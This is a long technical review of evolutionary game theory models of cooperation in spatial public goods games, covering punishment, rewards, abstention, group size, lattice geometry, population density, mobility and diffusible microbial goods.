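Best-reply updating removes the advantage of clusters in the public goods game. If r is below G, every player's best reply is to defect, even in the middle of a large cluster of cooperators. With imitation, a player there would keep cooperating as long as all its neighbours cooperated, because it would have no defector to copy.

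In the snowdrift game, a player's best reply is to cooperate if the share of cooperators among its neighbours is below 1 − u, which is also the share of cooperators in a mixed population. With four or eight neighbours, only a few shares are possible, so cooperation changes in steps as the cost rises. A player surrounded by defectors always cooperates, so cooperators never disappear. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found both features in simulations in 2005. Compared with a mixed population, their lattice lowered cooperation at low costs and raised it at high costs, the reverse of what Hauert and Doebeli had found.

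Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks*, repeated both sets of simulations and obtained the same results. They then tried best reply on lattices, on random networks and on networks with highly connected hubs. Each player updated with a probability of 10% per round, because simultaneous updating can make the population flip between all cooperators and all defectors. When half the players cooperated at the start, the type of network and the order of updating made almost no difference. With other starting shares on lattices, however, clusters could advance and change the outcome in games where the best reply is to match one's partner.

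Under other rules, a player keeps its strategy if its payoff reaches a target, or aspiration level, and switches otherwise, without comparing itself with anyone. The early work that Doebeli and Hauert review concerns repeated games between two partners, not lattices. Posch and colleagues showed in 1999 that a strategy that repeats a move after a high payoff and changes it after a low one can establish cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. On a lattice, any target above 0 would make a defector surrounded by defectors switch to contributing, so cooperators could return after dying out, which pairwise comparison does not allow.

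### A comparison across rules, and the position in 2009

Each earlier study had used its own combination of game, network and rule, so Roca and colleagues tested the combinations systematically in their 2008 paper. They fixed the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection at 1 and 0, then varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. This range includes the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, in which the best reply is to do what one's partner does. They used lattices with four, six or eight neighbours per player and compared each with a random network that had the same number of neighbours, to separate the effect of spatial arrangement from the effect of having few partners.

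In the prisoner's dilemma, lattices raised cooperation substantially only when players copied their best neighbour. With the replicator rule, the effect was negligible. In the stag hunt, lattices helped under every rule, although much less when players copied a neighbour or kept their own strategy with chances proportional to payoff. Lattices and random networks gave similar results with four neighbours but different results with six and eight, where the lattices' clustering coefficients are 0.4 and 0.43. The differences persisted when Roca and colleagues rewired a small share of the lattice links at random.

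These findings contradict Hauert's 2002 comparison, which found that the effect of space barely depended on the update rule. Roca and colleagues object that Hauert's simulations with random copying ran for less than a tenth of the time needed to reach a steady state. In their own simulations, the order of updating mattered little, except in some games played with the copy-the-best rule. Most of these exceptions had T above 5/3, and they included the game Huberman and Glance had used to challenge Nowak and May.

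The prisoner's dilemma result is weaker evidence against spatial reciprocity than it seems. Roca and colleagues averaged the share of cooperators over the whole range of payoffs, much of which is far harsher than the conditions under which lattice studies find cooperators. On the square lattice with pairwise comparison and no self-interaction, cooperators survive only when the temptation to defect is barely above 1, so their survival there hardly changes an average over values up to 2. The comparison also covers only pair games, so it leaves out the support that cooperators at the border of a cluster get from those further back when payoffs are accumulated.

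By 2009, biologists had proved that clustering brings altruists no net gain when selection is weak, the population cannot expand and neighbours compete directly for places. Ohtsuki and colleagues had shown that competition between players two steps apart can restore the gain, even under weak selection. In lattice simulations, contributors survived under pairwise comparison when payoffs had more influence, but the modellers had no formula for the threshold. Grafen and Archetti (2008) brought the two approaches closer by showing how to calculate relatedness on a network from the pattern of dispersal. Equivalent calculations for group games with accumulated payoffs came later.

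## Abstainers, punishers and rewarders on the lattice, 2002–2012

With accumulated payoffs and K = 0.5, cooperators on the square lattice die out when r is below 3.74, even if they form clusters. Modellers have therefore tried adding another type of player, who stays out of the game, fines defectors or rewards cooperators. The added types follow fixed strategies and spread by the same copying rule as everyone else. Punishers and rewarders must see who contributed in the current round, unlike players in the basic model, but they remember nothing afterwards.

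### Players who may stay out

In the 2002 model by Szabó and Hauert, an abstainer, which they called a loner, joins no pool and receives a fixed income σ. The others share the pool only among those who take part. In a group with n cooperators and m defectors, the payoffs are

cooperator: r × n / (n + m) − 1

defector: r × n / (n + m)

abstainer: σ

A cooperator or defector that finds no other participant also gets σ. This income is more than defectors earn among themselves (0) and less than cooperators earn among themselves (r − 1).

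Each type can therefore displace one of the others. With r = 3 and σ = 1, a cooperator surrounded only by cooperators and abstainers earns 2 if at least one neighbour cooperates, so clusters of cooperators grow into the abstainers' territory. Defectors then invade the clusters, as they would without abstainers at this r. Once a group contains only defectors, they earn 0 and start copying abstainers, and cooperators can expand again. This cyclic dominance, as in rock-paper-scissors, produces travelling waves on the grid.

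With σ = 1, K = 0.1 and focal payoffs, only abstainers survived below r = 2. Cooperators, defectors and abstainers coexisted between r = 2 and r = 4.60, and abstainers died out above that. In the compulsory game with the same settings, cooperators die out below r = 4.526, so over almost the whole range of coexistence they survive only because abstainers are present. The cooperators' share changed little across this range compared with the shares of the other two types. Szabó and Hauert concluded that volunteering stops defectors from taking over but cannot stabilise cooperation.

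Close to r = 2 there are very few defectors, and on a small grid they can die out by chance. Cooperators then take over because nobody is left to exploit them. A run that ends in full cooperation at such a low r therefore suggests that the grid was too small. Pair approximation greatly underestimated the threshold of the compulsory game, but it described the three-way coexistence well.

The cycle also sustains cooperation in mixed populations. On the lattice, however, cooperators no longer need abstainers once r is high enough. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2005) shows this for eight neighbours and randomly formed groups of five. Abstainers vanished above r = 3.01, almost exactly where cooperators begin to survive in the compulsory version, and defectors vanished above 3.68. The cycle also appeared when players copied their best neighbour. Under a third rule, in which 80%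 of players updated together and copied better neighbours with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, cooperators needed abstainers even at r = 3.8. Defectors usually surrounded the clusters of cooperators, but occasionally a cluster broke through into the area held by abstainers.

### The second-order problem

Punishers contribute and also pay to fine defectors. In *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010), each punisher imposes a quarter of the full fine on every defector in its group and pays a quarter of the full punishment cost each time. The amounts are divided by four because each player in a group of five has four co-players.

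Suppose a group contains one punisher, two plain cooperators and two defectors, with r = 3.5, a fine of 0.4 and a cost of 0.2. The defectors earn 2.0 each, the plain cooperators 1.1 and the punisher 1.0. The plain cooperators are called second-order free-riders because they benefit from the fines without paying for them. In a mixed population, plain cooperators displace the punishers, and defectors then displace the plain cooperators.

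In some models, punishment can sustain cooperation even in a mixed population. In *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010), players inherit probabilities of contributing and punishing instead of fixed types, and cooperation emerges above a critical r that depends on the punishment and the mutation rate. When punishment was effective and reduced the punisher's payoff only slightly, defectors practically vanished, and the gene for punishing began to drift because there was almost nobody left to punish. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, found that the second-order free-rider problem also eases under some conditions if r rises with the number of contributors. These models change the game or its players, whereas Helbing and colleagues kept r constant and the types fixed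 and changed only who interacts with whom.

### How punishers win territory

The simulations used a square lattice with groups of five, accumulated payoffs and K = 0.5. Cooperators, defectors, punishers and punishing defectors each started with a quarter of the sites. Punishing defectors fine other defectors without contributing themselves, and they usually died out quickly.

In one run at r = 4.4, with a fine and a cost of 0.1 each, defectors were the most common type after 10 Monte Carlo steps, and plain cooperators were the most common after 100. By step 500, plain cooperators and punishers occupied separate areas with defectors in between. By step 2,000, the plain cooperators were gone, and a few defectors survived among a large majority of punishers.

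Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, explain why plain cooperators and punishers separate, using a version of the game without defectors who punish. Early on, defectors reduce the contributors to small islands containing both types. With nobody to punish inside an island, the two types earn the same and copy each other at random, so one type soon takes over each small island. Plain cooperators and punishers then face defectors separately. Plain cooperators lose sites to defectors, while punishers gain sites from them without having to compete directly with plain cooperators, who would earn more by not punishing.

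Punishers get their advantage from the fines they impose at the border with defectors. On a straight border, a front-row punisher meets seven defectors across its five groups, counting each defector once for each group they share. The defector opposite meets seven punishers, counted the same way, so punishment gives the punisher an advantage there only if the fine exceeds the cost of imposing it.

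A lone defector surrounded by punishers meets four of them in each of its five groups and loses five times the fine. Each neighbouring punisher shares only two groups with the defector and bears half the punishment cost. With a fine and a cost of 0.1, the defector loses 0.5 and each of these punishers loses 0.05. A fine of 0.4 at a cost of 0.1 lowers the r at which the punishers outscore the defector from 8.33 to about 5.1. Punishment is most effective against scattered defectors, which are the hardest for plain cooperators to remove.

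Helbing and colleagues tested r = 2.0, 3.5 and 4.4 and found that punishers displaced every other type at each value if the fine was large enough. At higher r, punishers needed a lower ratio of fine to cost. At r = 3.8, plain cooperators can survive alongside defectors without punishers. With punishers present and a punishment cost of 0.1, however, plain cooperators disappeared abruptly once the fine passed a threshold, and defectors vanished at a fine of 0.326. Punishers also displaced plain cooperators in groups of 9 to 25 players. Results were similar on a random network with four neighbours per player.

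### How long it takes, and what can stop it

Punishers outcompete plain cooperators only because defectors invade both. If the fine is high enough to remove defectors early, the remaining plain cooperators and punishers earn equal payoffs, and one type replaces the other only by random copying. This can take up to ten million Monte Carlo steps on a 400 × 400 grid. Punishers usually take over because they are the majority when defectors disappear.

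Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) showed in *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* that a few new defectors greatly speed up the replacement of plain cooperators by punishers. They started a 1,600 × 1,600 grid with 60% punishers and 40% plain cooperators. Without mutations, the shares had hardly changed after 10,000 steps. When players switched to a random type with a probability of one in a million, defectors appeared, spread through the plain cooperators and gave way to punishers. Mutation rates of about one in a hundred or more broke up the clusters, much as mixing would, and defectors took over almost the whole grid.

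In the earlier study by Brandt and colleagues, which used groups of three, punishers did not take over the grid. Hauert (2007), in *Reward & Punishment*, describes the version without reputation. Punishment lowered the r that cooperation needed, but cooperators and defectors no longer coexisted. Depending on the starting shares and arrangement, the grid ended up either full of defectors or frozen in a mixture of punishers and plain cooperators. As r rose, the punishers' share of this mixture fell, because plain cooperators became better at displacing defectors. The outcome probably differs from that of Helbing and colleagues because of the copying rule. A pattern can freeze only if players with equal payoffs don't copy each other, whereas under pairwise comparison they do so half the time. Helbing and colleagues also ran their simulations for much longer.

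A high cost of punishing can also defeat punishers on the lattice. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, studied harsher punishment, in which a punisher pays the full cost for each defector in a group instead of a quarter of it. At r = 2 and a cost of 0.8, punishers advanced against defectors once the fine exceeded 0.997. When plain cooperators were also present, defectors still generally won until the fine reached 1.48. All three coexisted between 1.48 and 2.10, and punishers won only above 2.10.

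At a straight border with a fine of 1.2, a front-row punisher earns −3.4 and the defector opposite earns −5.6, but a plain cooperator in the punisher's place would earn 2.2. Plain cooperators therefore spread along the border in a layer one player thick. They fine nobody, so defectors can advance into the punishers' territory wherever plain cooperators gather. In this case, separate domains do not solve the second-order problem, because it returns at the border.

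Punishment may also work without separate domains. In *Cooperation in spatial public good games depends on the locality effects*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) independently varied whether players played the game, punished and copied others locally or across the whole population. Cooperation was most robust when the game and the punishment were local but the copying was global. Helbing and colleagues' account cannot explain this result, because it relies on islands of one type, which form through local copying.

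### Defectors who punish

The 2010 work also included punishing defectors, which pay to fine others and, being defectors, are fined themselves. Even so, at r = 3.8 they could survive among plain cooperators and help them if the cost of punishing was below about 0.095. They exploited the cooperators but drove out the ordinary defectors, and the cooperators and punishing defectors spread together in a nearly constant ratio.

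This alliance broke down when fines were too high. At a cost of 0.01, ordinary defectors returned once the fine exceeded 2.17, and punishing defectors vanished above 3.88. Punishing defectors also fine each other, so a higher fine leaves too few of them to hold back ordinary defectors. At very high fines, the outcome was the same as without punishment.

### Paying into a common fund

Societies often punish through institutions that cost money whether or not anyone breaks the rules. Szolnoki and colleagues modelled such institutions in their 2011 study of pool punishment. A fund-payer contributes to the public good and also pays a fixed amount into a punishment fund in each of its five groups, regardless of who is in them. A defector pays a fixed fine in every group that contains at least one fund-payer.

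The second-order problem is worse for fund-payers than for individual punishers. Individual punishers earn as much as plain cooperators when no defectors are nearby, but fund-payers always earn less, so plain cooperators invade their territory at any positive cost. In a mixed population, fund-payers can prevail only if they also fine plain cooperators. On the lattice they can survive without these fines, mostly as part of a cycle in which plain cooperators replace fund-payers, fund-payers replace defectors, and defectors replace plain cooperators.

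At r = 2 and a cost of 0.01, raising the fine first let fund-payers survive among defectors and then take over the lattice. Raising it further brought back defectors and plain cooperators and reduced the share of fund-payers, because a higher fine hurts defectors, who keep plain cooperators in check. At r = 3.8, fund-payers died out if the cost was too high, whereas in the 2010 model a large enough fine always lets individual punishers eliminate defectors.

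Simulations on small grids can miss such cycles. At r = 2, with a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, a grid with sides of 390 sites filled with fund-payers when it started from a random mixture. The same grid settled into the three-way cycle when it started from large blocks of each type, and where the two outcomes met, the cycle replaced the fund-payers. From a random start, the cycle appeared reliably only on grids with sides of more than 1,500 sites.

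Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó let individual punishers compete directly with punishers who paid into a fund. Individual punishers won over most of the parameter range. Fund-payers survived only when individual punishment was weak, with a quarter of the fine and the cost.

### Why a larger reward can bring defectors back

Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, replaced the punishers with rewarders, who contribute and also pay to reward the other contributors in their groups. Here too, each rewarder gives every other contributor a quarter of the reward and pays a quarter of the cost for each. Plain cooperators receive rewards without giving any.

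At r = 2, clustering alone leaves only defectors. With a cost of 0.01, a small reward let rewarders survive among defectors, and a slightly larger one let them take over. When the reward rose above 0.775, plain cooperators appeared and defectors returned. Defectors vanished again only above about 0.873, leaving plain cooperators and rewarders.

Between those two values, the reward is large enough for plain cooperators to live among rewarders, where they earn slightly more because they don't bear the cost of rewarding. Once they spread away from the rewarders, they lose the rewards, and at r = 2 defectors easily displace them. Rewarders then displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again. A larger reward thus helps defectors by sustaining the plain cooperators they exploit. A higher r can also help defectors. At r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.05, they reached about 19% of the population in this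 cycle, considerably more than at r = 2.

At r = 4.4 plain cooperators can survive without rewards, and they compete with rewarders for sites held by defectors, as in the punishment model. Tiny differences in the reward decide which type wins. With a cost of 0.001, plain cooperators won at a reward of 0.003 and rewarders won at 0.004.

These are the surviving types at r = 2 as the fine or reward rises, for low costs:

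| Added type | Survivors, from the lowest to the highest fine or reward |
|---|---|
| Individual punishers | Defectors → punishers |
| Fund-payers | Defectors → defectors and fund-payers → fund-payers → all three types |
| Rewarders | Defectors → defectors and rewarders → rewarders → all three types → cooperators and rewarders |

Lowering the cost of rewards may not help either, at least in a related game. In *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (2026), investors on a lattice can promise a reward to trustees who return their money. The share of investors offering a reward was highest when its cost was close to a threshold of 0.5, and fell when the cost was lower.

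Szolnoki and Perc concluded that rewards promote cooperation less efficiently than punishment. Individual punishers stop paying once the defectors around them are gone, while rewarders keep paying as long as there are contributors to reward. A reward therefore has to be much larger relative to its cost than a fine does.

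## Group size, neighbourhood and starting density, 2009–2025

Without punishers or rewarders, the r cooperators need to survive depends on how many players share a pool, which players are neighbours, and how many cooperators there are at the start. Most studies that varied these conditions kept the basic game and had players update by imitation, so their results show the effect of the geometry.

### Larger groups

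The effect of larger groups on cooperators depends on whether one compares r or r/G. In Hauert and Szabó's 2003 comparison, the survival threshold rose with group size when measured as r but fell when measured as r/G. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) also reports calculated thresholds for r that rise with group size.

At a constant r/G, a contribution gives each member the same amount whatever the group size. At r/G = 0.6, one unit contributed creates 3 units in a group of five and about 181 in a group of 301. Comparisons at equal r/G therefore favour larger groups. In a well-mixed population this advantage does not help cooperators, who need r/G above 1 at any group size.

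Modellers had traditionally assumed that very large groups on a lattice would behave like a mixed population, since almost everyone would interact with everyone else. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, tested this with groups of 5 to 445 players on square lattices 400 to 1,600 sites wide. Each group was a patch of sites around a central player, so a player belonged to as many groups as its own group had members. Players accumulated their payoffs, and K was a tenth of G. The r/G that cooperators needed fell as groups grew, with no sign of a return to 1. When players could copy anyone in their own group, cooperators died out just below the threshold, at r/G = 0.74 in groups of five and at 0.24 (r = 72) in groups of 301.

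The weighted neighbourhood shows why. Suppose each group is a square block of n × n sites, so that G = n². On a straight border, a front-row cooperator is one row closer to the interior than the defector facing it. Its income is therefore higher by the contributions of one full row of cooperators, whose weights add up to n³. Each unit of weight pays r/n², so the row is worth rn, while the cooperator's own contributions cost n². The cooperator earns more if

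r/G > 1/n

The threshold for a block of cooperators to advance is r/G = 1/3 for groups of nine and about 0.06 for groups of 289. Adding up the weights around a lone defector gives the opposite trend. The four cooperators next to it earn more than it does only if r/G > n, where n is the side length of the square group, so the threshold is 3 for groups of nine and 17 for groups of 289. Larger groups make it easier for a block of cooperators to advance but harder to remove the last defectors.

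Both effects appear in the simulations. Szolnoki and Perc found that cooperators and defectors coexisted over a wider range of r/G as groups grew. In the run with 301 players per group and r/G = 0.24, which started from a prepared pattern, cooperators first drove the defectors close to extinction. The few remaining defectors then earned so much that players around them copied them, and within about 400 Monte Carlo steps the cooperators were in irreversible decline. In groups of five, defectors advanced from the start. This recovery of rare defectors limits cooperators in large groups and explains why the simulated threshold is far above the straight-border value.

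The r/G that cooperators needed also depended on how far away players could copy others. It was lowest when players copied only their four nearest neighbours and highest when they could copy anyone who shared a group with them, because a successful defector then attracts imitators from far away. With focal payoffs and the widest copying range, an intermediate group size was best for cooperators, although even in the largest groups they needed an r/G below the 0.915 required in groups of five. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that cooperators benefit when players earn part of their payoff from others they cannot copy. An earlier study of pair games found the opposite.

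Flores and colleagues cite this study and two on pair games for the claim that larger groups eventually stop helping cooperators and the population behaves as if it were mixed. This did not happen in the group game with groups of up to 445 players. It must happen at some size on a finite grid, because no r is high enough to sustain cooperation once the whole population forms a single group.

### Five lattices compared

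Flores and colleagues (2022) ran the same game on five two-dimensional lattices with 10,000 to 30,000 players, K = 0.1 and half the players cooperating at the start. Lattices with more neighbours needed a higher return when measured by r, but a lower one when measured by r/G. In the range where cooperators and defectors coexist, the focal game produced the most cooperators with the Moore neighbourhood, followed by the triangular, kagome, square and honeycomb lattices. Cubic and four-dimensional lattices did not fit this order, so the number of neighbours does not fully explain the differences.

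They then lowered the noise to K = 0.001, where the share of cooperators in the focal game changed only at r/G = 1/2 and r/G = 1. Takiguchi and Nemoto found jumps at the same two values on their random network without noise. Between them, the lattices behaved differently:

| Lattice | Group size | Neighbours shared by two adjacent players | Focal game, r/G between 1/2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 4 | 0 | A few clusters from the start survive, frozen |
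| Square, von Neumann | 5 | 0 | Cooperators die out |
| Kagome | 5 | 1 | Both types coexist |
| Triangular | 7 | 2 | Both types coexist |
| Square, Moore | 9 | 2 or 4 | Both types coexist |

The square and kagome lattices have the same group size, so the difference between them must come from the shared neighbours. On the square lattice at r = 4, cooperators in a 2 × 2 block score higher than the defectors around them, because each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and each adjacent defector has one. If the defector above the block's left column becomes a cooperator, the defector above the right column then has two cooperating neighbours, as many as the cooperator below it. It would copy that cooperator only if r were above 5, so the block cannot complete a new row.

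On the kagome lattice, every player belongs to two triangles. Suppose three cooperators fill one triangle and one defector in a neighbouring triangle switches to cooperation. The remaining defector in that triangle now has two cooperating neighbours. The cooperator at the corner shared by the two triangles also gains one, giving it three. If r is above 2.5, this cooperator earns more than the defector, and the cluster can fill the triangle and move on to the next.

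With accumulated payoffs there were more cooperators at the same r/G, and the order of the lattices stayed the same except that the square lattice now had more cooperators than the kagome. On the honeycomb lattice, clusters could now expand. Flores and colleagues kept K at 0.1 while the number of groups per player rose, so lattices with more neighbours had slightly less noise per group, which probably helped them a little.

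Shared neighbours change each site's weight, which is the number of groups it shares with a given player. On the kagome lattice, the four nearest neighbours have weight 3 and eight sites further out have weight 1. On the square lattice, eight sites have weight 2 and four have weight 1. Cooperators in a triangle therefore support one another more strongly, but a defector beside a cooperator shares in three of its five contributions, compared with two on the square lattice. At r = 4, a lone defector among cooperators earns 3.4 more than its neighbours on the kagome lattice and 2.6 more on the square lattice. The lack of triangles matters less on the square lattice in this version of the game, because its overlapping groups already link players who are not neighbours.

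### How many cooperators there are at the start

Flores and colleagues tested how large a cluster must be to survive by placing a single group of cooperators among defectors on square and kagome lattices, with accumulated payoffs, r/G = 0.8 and almost no noise. They began with one seed cooperator, added others around it in order of weight, and ran 1,000 simulations for each cluster size. With two or fewer additional cooperators, cooperation always died out on both lattices. With three to five, it survived more often on the kagome lattice, and with six to twelve, more often on the square lattice. Whenever cooperation survived, it spread to the same level as from a random start with half the players cooperating, about 54% of players on the square lattice and 22% on the kagome lattice.

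The payoffs at r = 4 explain most of this. Three cooperators filling a kagome triangle earn 3.8 each, and the defectors next to them earn 4. When the seed and all four of its neighbours cooperate, the outer cooperators on the kagome lattice earn 5.4 and the defectors still earn 4, so the cluster can grow. On the square lattice the same five players form a cross whose arms earn 4.6, while a defector in the notch between two arms earns 4.8. The cross becomes safe only when cooperators also fill the notches, making a 3 × 3 block whose corners earn 5.4 against 4 for the defectors next to them. Adding cooperators beyond the sites with the highest weight, four on the kagome lattice and eight on the square, generally brought no further benefit.

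A random start with half the players cooperating contains many large clusters of cooperators, so the final share of cooperators hardly depends on the exact starting share. Large clusters are rare when only 10% of players cooperate at the start. From that start, cooperation died out on the square lattice but survived on the kagome lattice, even though the square lattice has more than twice as many cooperators as the kagome when both start from half. The usual survival thresholds for the square lattice therefore show whether cooperators can persist once they are common, which is easier than spreading when they are rare.

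Yang, Rong and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, looked at a more demanding outcome, a single connected cluster of cooperators that spans the grid. Percolation theory studies when randomly occupied sites join up in this way. On a square lattice it happens once about 59% of sites are occupied. Yang and colleagues used Nowak and May's payoffs with four neighbours and no self-interaction. One random player at a time copied the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. The starting share of cooperators needed for a giant cluster depended on b, the temptation payoff:

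| Temptation b | Starting share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | 75.5% |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | 100% |
| 3/2 to 2 | 95.5% |
| Above 2 | 100% |

When the temptation to defect, b, is below 4/3, a lone defector gains one imitator, and the pair stops growing because the cooperators around it have more successful cooperators to copy. Scattered defectors ruin small patches, but a giant cluster of cooperators forms if those remaining still connect. This requires a starting density of cooperators above 59%, because some of them switch to defection before the pattern freezes. With b between 4/3 and 3/2, a single defector on a 99 × 99 grid grew into a net that cut the cooperators into small clusters. Oddly, a giant cluster can form again when b is between 3/2 and 2, and the study gives no mechanism for this.

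These shares probably apply only when players copy their best neighbour, because Szabó and Tőke found that the starting arrangement did not matter under pairwise comparison. Yang and colleagues did not determine whether their transition also occurs under that rule.

### Empty sites

In the basic model every site has a player. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation*, left a random share of sites permanently empty and ran the group game with accumulated payoffs and K = 0.5. Leaving some sites empty lowered both the survival and the takeover threshold. Below about 60% occupancy, the survival threshold kept falling, but cooperators could no longer take over at any r.

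Cooperators could dominate at the lowest r when about 62% of sites were occupied on the square lattice and 55% on the triangular lattice. Both values are slightly above the percolation thresholds, 59% and 50%. Wang and colleagues explain that at lower densities gaps cut cooperators off from one another, while at higher densities defectors split them up. At r/G = 0.8, snapshots with 40% and 95% of sites occupied showed separate clusters of cooperators, whereas at 71% a single cluster ran across the lattice. When players could also copy group members who were not neighbours, clusters could connect more easily and the best density was lower, as expected from this explanation.

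Part of the gain arises simply because vacancies make groups smaller, and Wang and colleagues note that smaller groups need a lower r. With 62% of sites occupied, a group has about 3.5 members on average. If only the players present share the pool, then at r = 3.75 a unit contributed in a group of three returns 1.25 to the contributor, so there is no dilemma in that group.

In pair games, unlike public goods games, the payoff from each interaction does not depend on how many others are present. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too*, still found a best density for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on square, honeycomb, triangular and cubic lattices, so vacancies help clusters even when group size plays no role. The claim that this density sits at the percolation threshold is less exact than it looks, because the paper uses a threshold of 0.5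 for the square lattice, which applies when links are removed at random. When players are removed at random, the threshold is 0.59. The paper's thresholds for the other three lattices have the same error.

The best density for cooperation also depended on whether players imitated their neighbours. When they replied to their neighbours' current strategies instead of copying them, connections between cooperators no longer mattered, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only fell as the lattice filled up.

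### Players who move or change groups

If some sites are empty, players can also move. *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008) describes two opposing effects of movement. It brings players into contact with more others, which dissolves clusters and makes the population more like a well-mixed one. It also reduces competition between neighbours, the competition that cancels the benefit of clustering in Taylor's model.

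*Does mobility decrease cooperation?* reports broad conditions under which cooperation persists or increases among memoryless players who move at random. One reason, according to *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015), which covers the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, is that clusters of cooperators can absorb wandering defectors, who copy the successful players around them. This works as long as movement is not extremely fast and the population is not too sparse.

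Cardillo, Meloni and colleagues (2012), in *Velocity-enhanced Cooperation of Moving Agents playing Public Goods Games*, scattered players over a plane instead of a lattice. At every step each player moved a fixed distance in a random direction, formed a group with everyone within a distance of 1 (about seven members in all), and might then copy a neighbour that had earned more. At r = 5.75, cooperation rose with speed up to about 0.02 per step, then fell, and vanished at about 0.1. At that speed, cooperators needed r of about 7 to survive, as in a mixed population. Slow movement gave cooperators time to find one another and build clusters before the groups changed.

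Cardillo and colleagues varied the distance within which players interact and found that cooperators did best at an intermediate group size. They link this to the percolation threshold, which they put at a distance of about 1.77. But their condition for the threshold is an average of more than two neighbours. At the density they used, this is met at a distance of about 0.56, so the match with the simulations results from an arithmetic error.

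Players can also change partners without moving. In *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, Miszczak (2025) gave each player on a 64 × 64 grid a group drawn at random from its four or eight neighbours. Some players, called roaming agents, redrew their group with probability one half after each round. Small numbers of roaming agents could lower the r that cooperators needed, but large numbers raised it.

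The benefit of roaming is doubtful on the lattice. It appeared mainly when all players updated together. When one player updated at a time, it was weaker with four neighbours and almost disappeared with eight. The gains were clearer in a version without a lattice, where players drew partners from the whole population. Those runs also updated everyone together and lasted only about 2,000 steps, far fewer than in most threshold measurements.

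### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

In the models so far, every contribution adds the same amount to the pool, but some public goods, such as a bridge, are useless until enough people have contributed. In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2010) gave every member of a group a benefit of r if the number of cooperators reached a threshold, and nothing otherwise. Cooperators contributed 1 either way. Players accumulated payoffs, and K was 0.5.

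With a threshold of one contributor, a small share of cooperators survived even at a very low r, because a single cooperator was enough to provide the public good for its whole group. Clustering gave them no advantage, since further contributors added nothing. At higher r, an intermediate threshold produced the most cooperation, on square and triangular lattices and in groups of 7 to 25.

In snapshots for groups of 25 at r/G = 0.6, scattered cooperators lived among defectors when the threshold was 2 contributors. With a threshold of 22, almost no group reached the minimum, so cooperators contributed without return and died out within about 100 steps. With a threshold of 17, cooperators in sparse areas died out quickly, but the few dense areas that reached the minimum spread until they covered most of the grid. Defectors who invade such an area can push its groups below the threshold, which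 lowers every member's payoff by 15. In the linear game, losing one contributor would lower each member's payoff by only 0.6.

The threshold also changes the dilemma. In a group with exactly 17 cooperators, any cooperator would lose 15 by withdrawing its contribution of 1, so contributing is in its own interest. Cooperators can coexist with defectors in threshold games even in a well-mixed population, so the comparison with the linear game does not measure the effect of clustering alone.

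Czárán and Scheuring (2025), in *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, studied groups of nine with focal payoffs on a grid of 90,000 players. The good was worth 1 to each member. At a cost of 0.15, cooperators stayed rare or died out when the good required at least one or two contributors, and coexisted with defectors when it required three to five. When it required six or seven, they could take over completely if selection was weak. The run with a threshold of seven needed to start with 80% cooperators.

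Defectors do badly at high thresholds because they cannot form large clusters. If seven of the nine players must contribute, a defector with more than one defecting neighbour earns nothing. Defectors therefore survive only alone or in pairs, and under weak selection these easily vanish by chance. At costs of 0.20 and above, however, defectors won at the high thresholds.

Whether noise helped cooperators also depended on the cost of contributing. At a threshold of four, weaker selection led to more cooperators when the cost was low and fewer when it was high. Czárán and Scheuring attribute this to the shape of the clusters. Strong selection breaks up large patches of either type, which helps the rarer type. Defectors are rarer at low cost, and cooperators are rarer at high cost.

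Movement harmed cooperators when Czárán and Scheuring let neighbouring players swap places on a grid with no empty sites. At a threshold of four and a cost above 0.15, about three swaps for every ten updates were enough to eliminate cooperators at practically any strength of selection. On a full grid, a defector takes the place of any cooperator that moves out of a cluster.

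## Microbes and goods that diffuse, 2009–2014

In a colony of microbes on a surface, cells replace their neighbours by dividing, with each daughter taking a site beside its parent. Many microbes also use resources to secrete a substance that feeds or protects the cells around them, and mutants that don't make it still benefit. Biologists can therefore watch cooperators and defectors compete in a dish. The main difference from the public goods game is that the substance diffuses beyond the edge of a group, and cells close to the producer get more of it than distant ones.

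Baker's yeast, the standard example, secretes invertase, an enzyme that splits table sugar into glucose and fructose outside the cell. According to the 2013 primer *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the cell that makes the enzyme captures only about 1% of these simple sugars, and the rest diffuse away to other cells.

### How far the good travels

*Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* (Allen, Gore and Nowak, 2013) models a colony as a lattice with one cell on every site. A producer gives up payoff c to make a good worth b in total. Each unit of the good moves at random from cell to cell until one of them uses it. It takes λ steps on average, and each cell it visits, including the producer, uses it with probability 1/(1 + λ). When a cell dies, its neighbours compete to fill the empty site, a rule called death-birth updating.

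Let φ₀ be the share of the good that the producer uses itself and φ₁ the share that each nearest neighbour uses. Selection favours producers if

b/c > 1/(φ₀ + φ₁)

Here "favours" means that a single producer is more likely to take over a population of non-producers than a single non-producer is to take over a population of producers. The condition holds for any strength of selection in a well-mixed population or a single row of cells, and for weak selection on other lattices.

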